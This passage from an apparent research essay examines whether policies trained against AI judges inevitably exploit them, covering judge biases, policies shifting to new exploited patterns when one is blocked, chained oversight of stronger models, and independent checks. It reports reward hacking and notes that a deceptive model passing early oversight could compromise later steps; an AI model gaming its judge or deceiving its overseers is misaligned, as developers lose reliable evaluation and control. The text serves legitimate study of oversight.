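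A judge's skill also varies with how it is used. Fable 5, the only model that consistently improved with more reasoning, scored 48 percent at its lowest effort and 60 percent at its highest. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the two proposals swapped places. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Hiding that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, though this is a small sample. Changes to the procedure can matter even more for mathematics. When Zhou made a judge commit to its own answer first, most of its false positives disappeared. Neither the judge's weights nor the policy had changed, so a gap computed from the two models' general skill would have stayed the same.

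### What "unavoidable" would require

The claim that no training method avoids exploitation needs at least three assumptions, and a large capability gap doesn't supply any of them.

One assumption is that the judge stays fixed. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, retraining a judge extended the range over which it was reliable, but that range was still limited. Fixing flaws one at a time may achieve less. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one pattern that the judge accepted, and each time the policy switched to another. They had correctly predicted which one in three of the four runs. But these policies had 14 patterns mixed into their training data, so others remained after one was blocked.

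Developers can also replace the judge with a stronger one as policies improve. Engels and colleagues analyse a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. In some of their calculations, splitting a large capability gap into several steps raises the chance of success from about 5 percent to about 95 percent. But if the overseen model has the advantage even when both models are equally capable in general, a single step seems to be best. The calculation also treats the steps as independent and assumes that any model that passes is trustworthy. A deceptive model that passed early could compromise every later step.

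The next assumption is unlimited search. A flaw does no harm if training ends before the policy finds it, and drawing a single answer from the starting policy applies no optimization pressure. But limiting search also gives up any improvement that more search would have brought. If quality rises before it falls, a modest set of labelled answers can show roughly where to stop. In many of the small-model runs with learned judges, quality never rises, so training against that judge gains nothing. In either case the developer can avoid exploitation but may not get the better policy they wanted.

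The last assumption is that no independent check exists. The theorem by Moya, Thornley and Lin comes closest to proving that exploitation is unavoidable, since it rules out any guaranteed correction based only on the judge's verdicts. But the theorem doesn't depend on capability. It applies equally to a judge far more skilled than the policy, as long as that judge accepts some right answers and some wrong ones. A guarantee is impossible because the verdicts are the only information about which answers are right.

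Other information can come from unit tests, an answer key for a sample of the problems, or the judge's own solution if it can produce one. The half-billion-parameter judge that withstood a policy three times its size had a reference answer to compare with. For research proposals, an independent check might mean carrying out some of the proposed studies, which is slow and expensive but doesn't depend on the judge.
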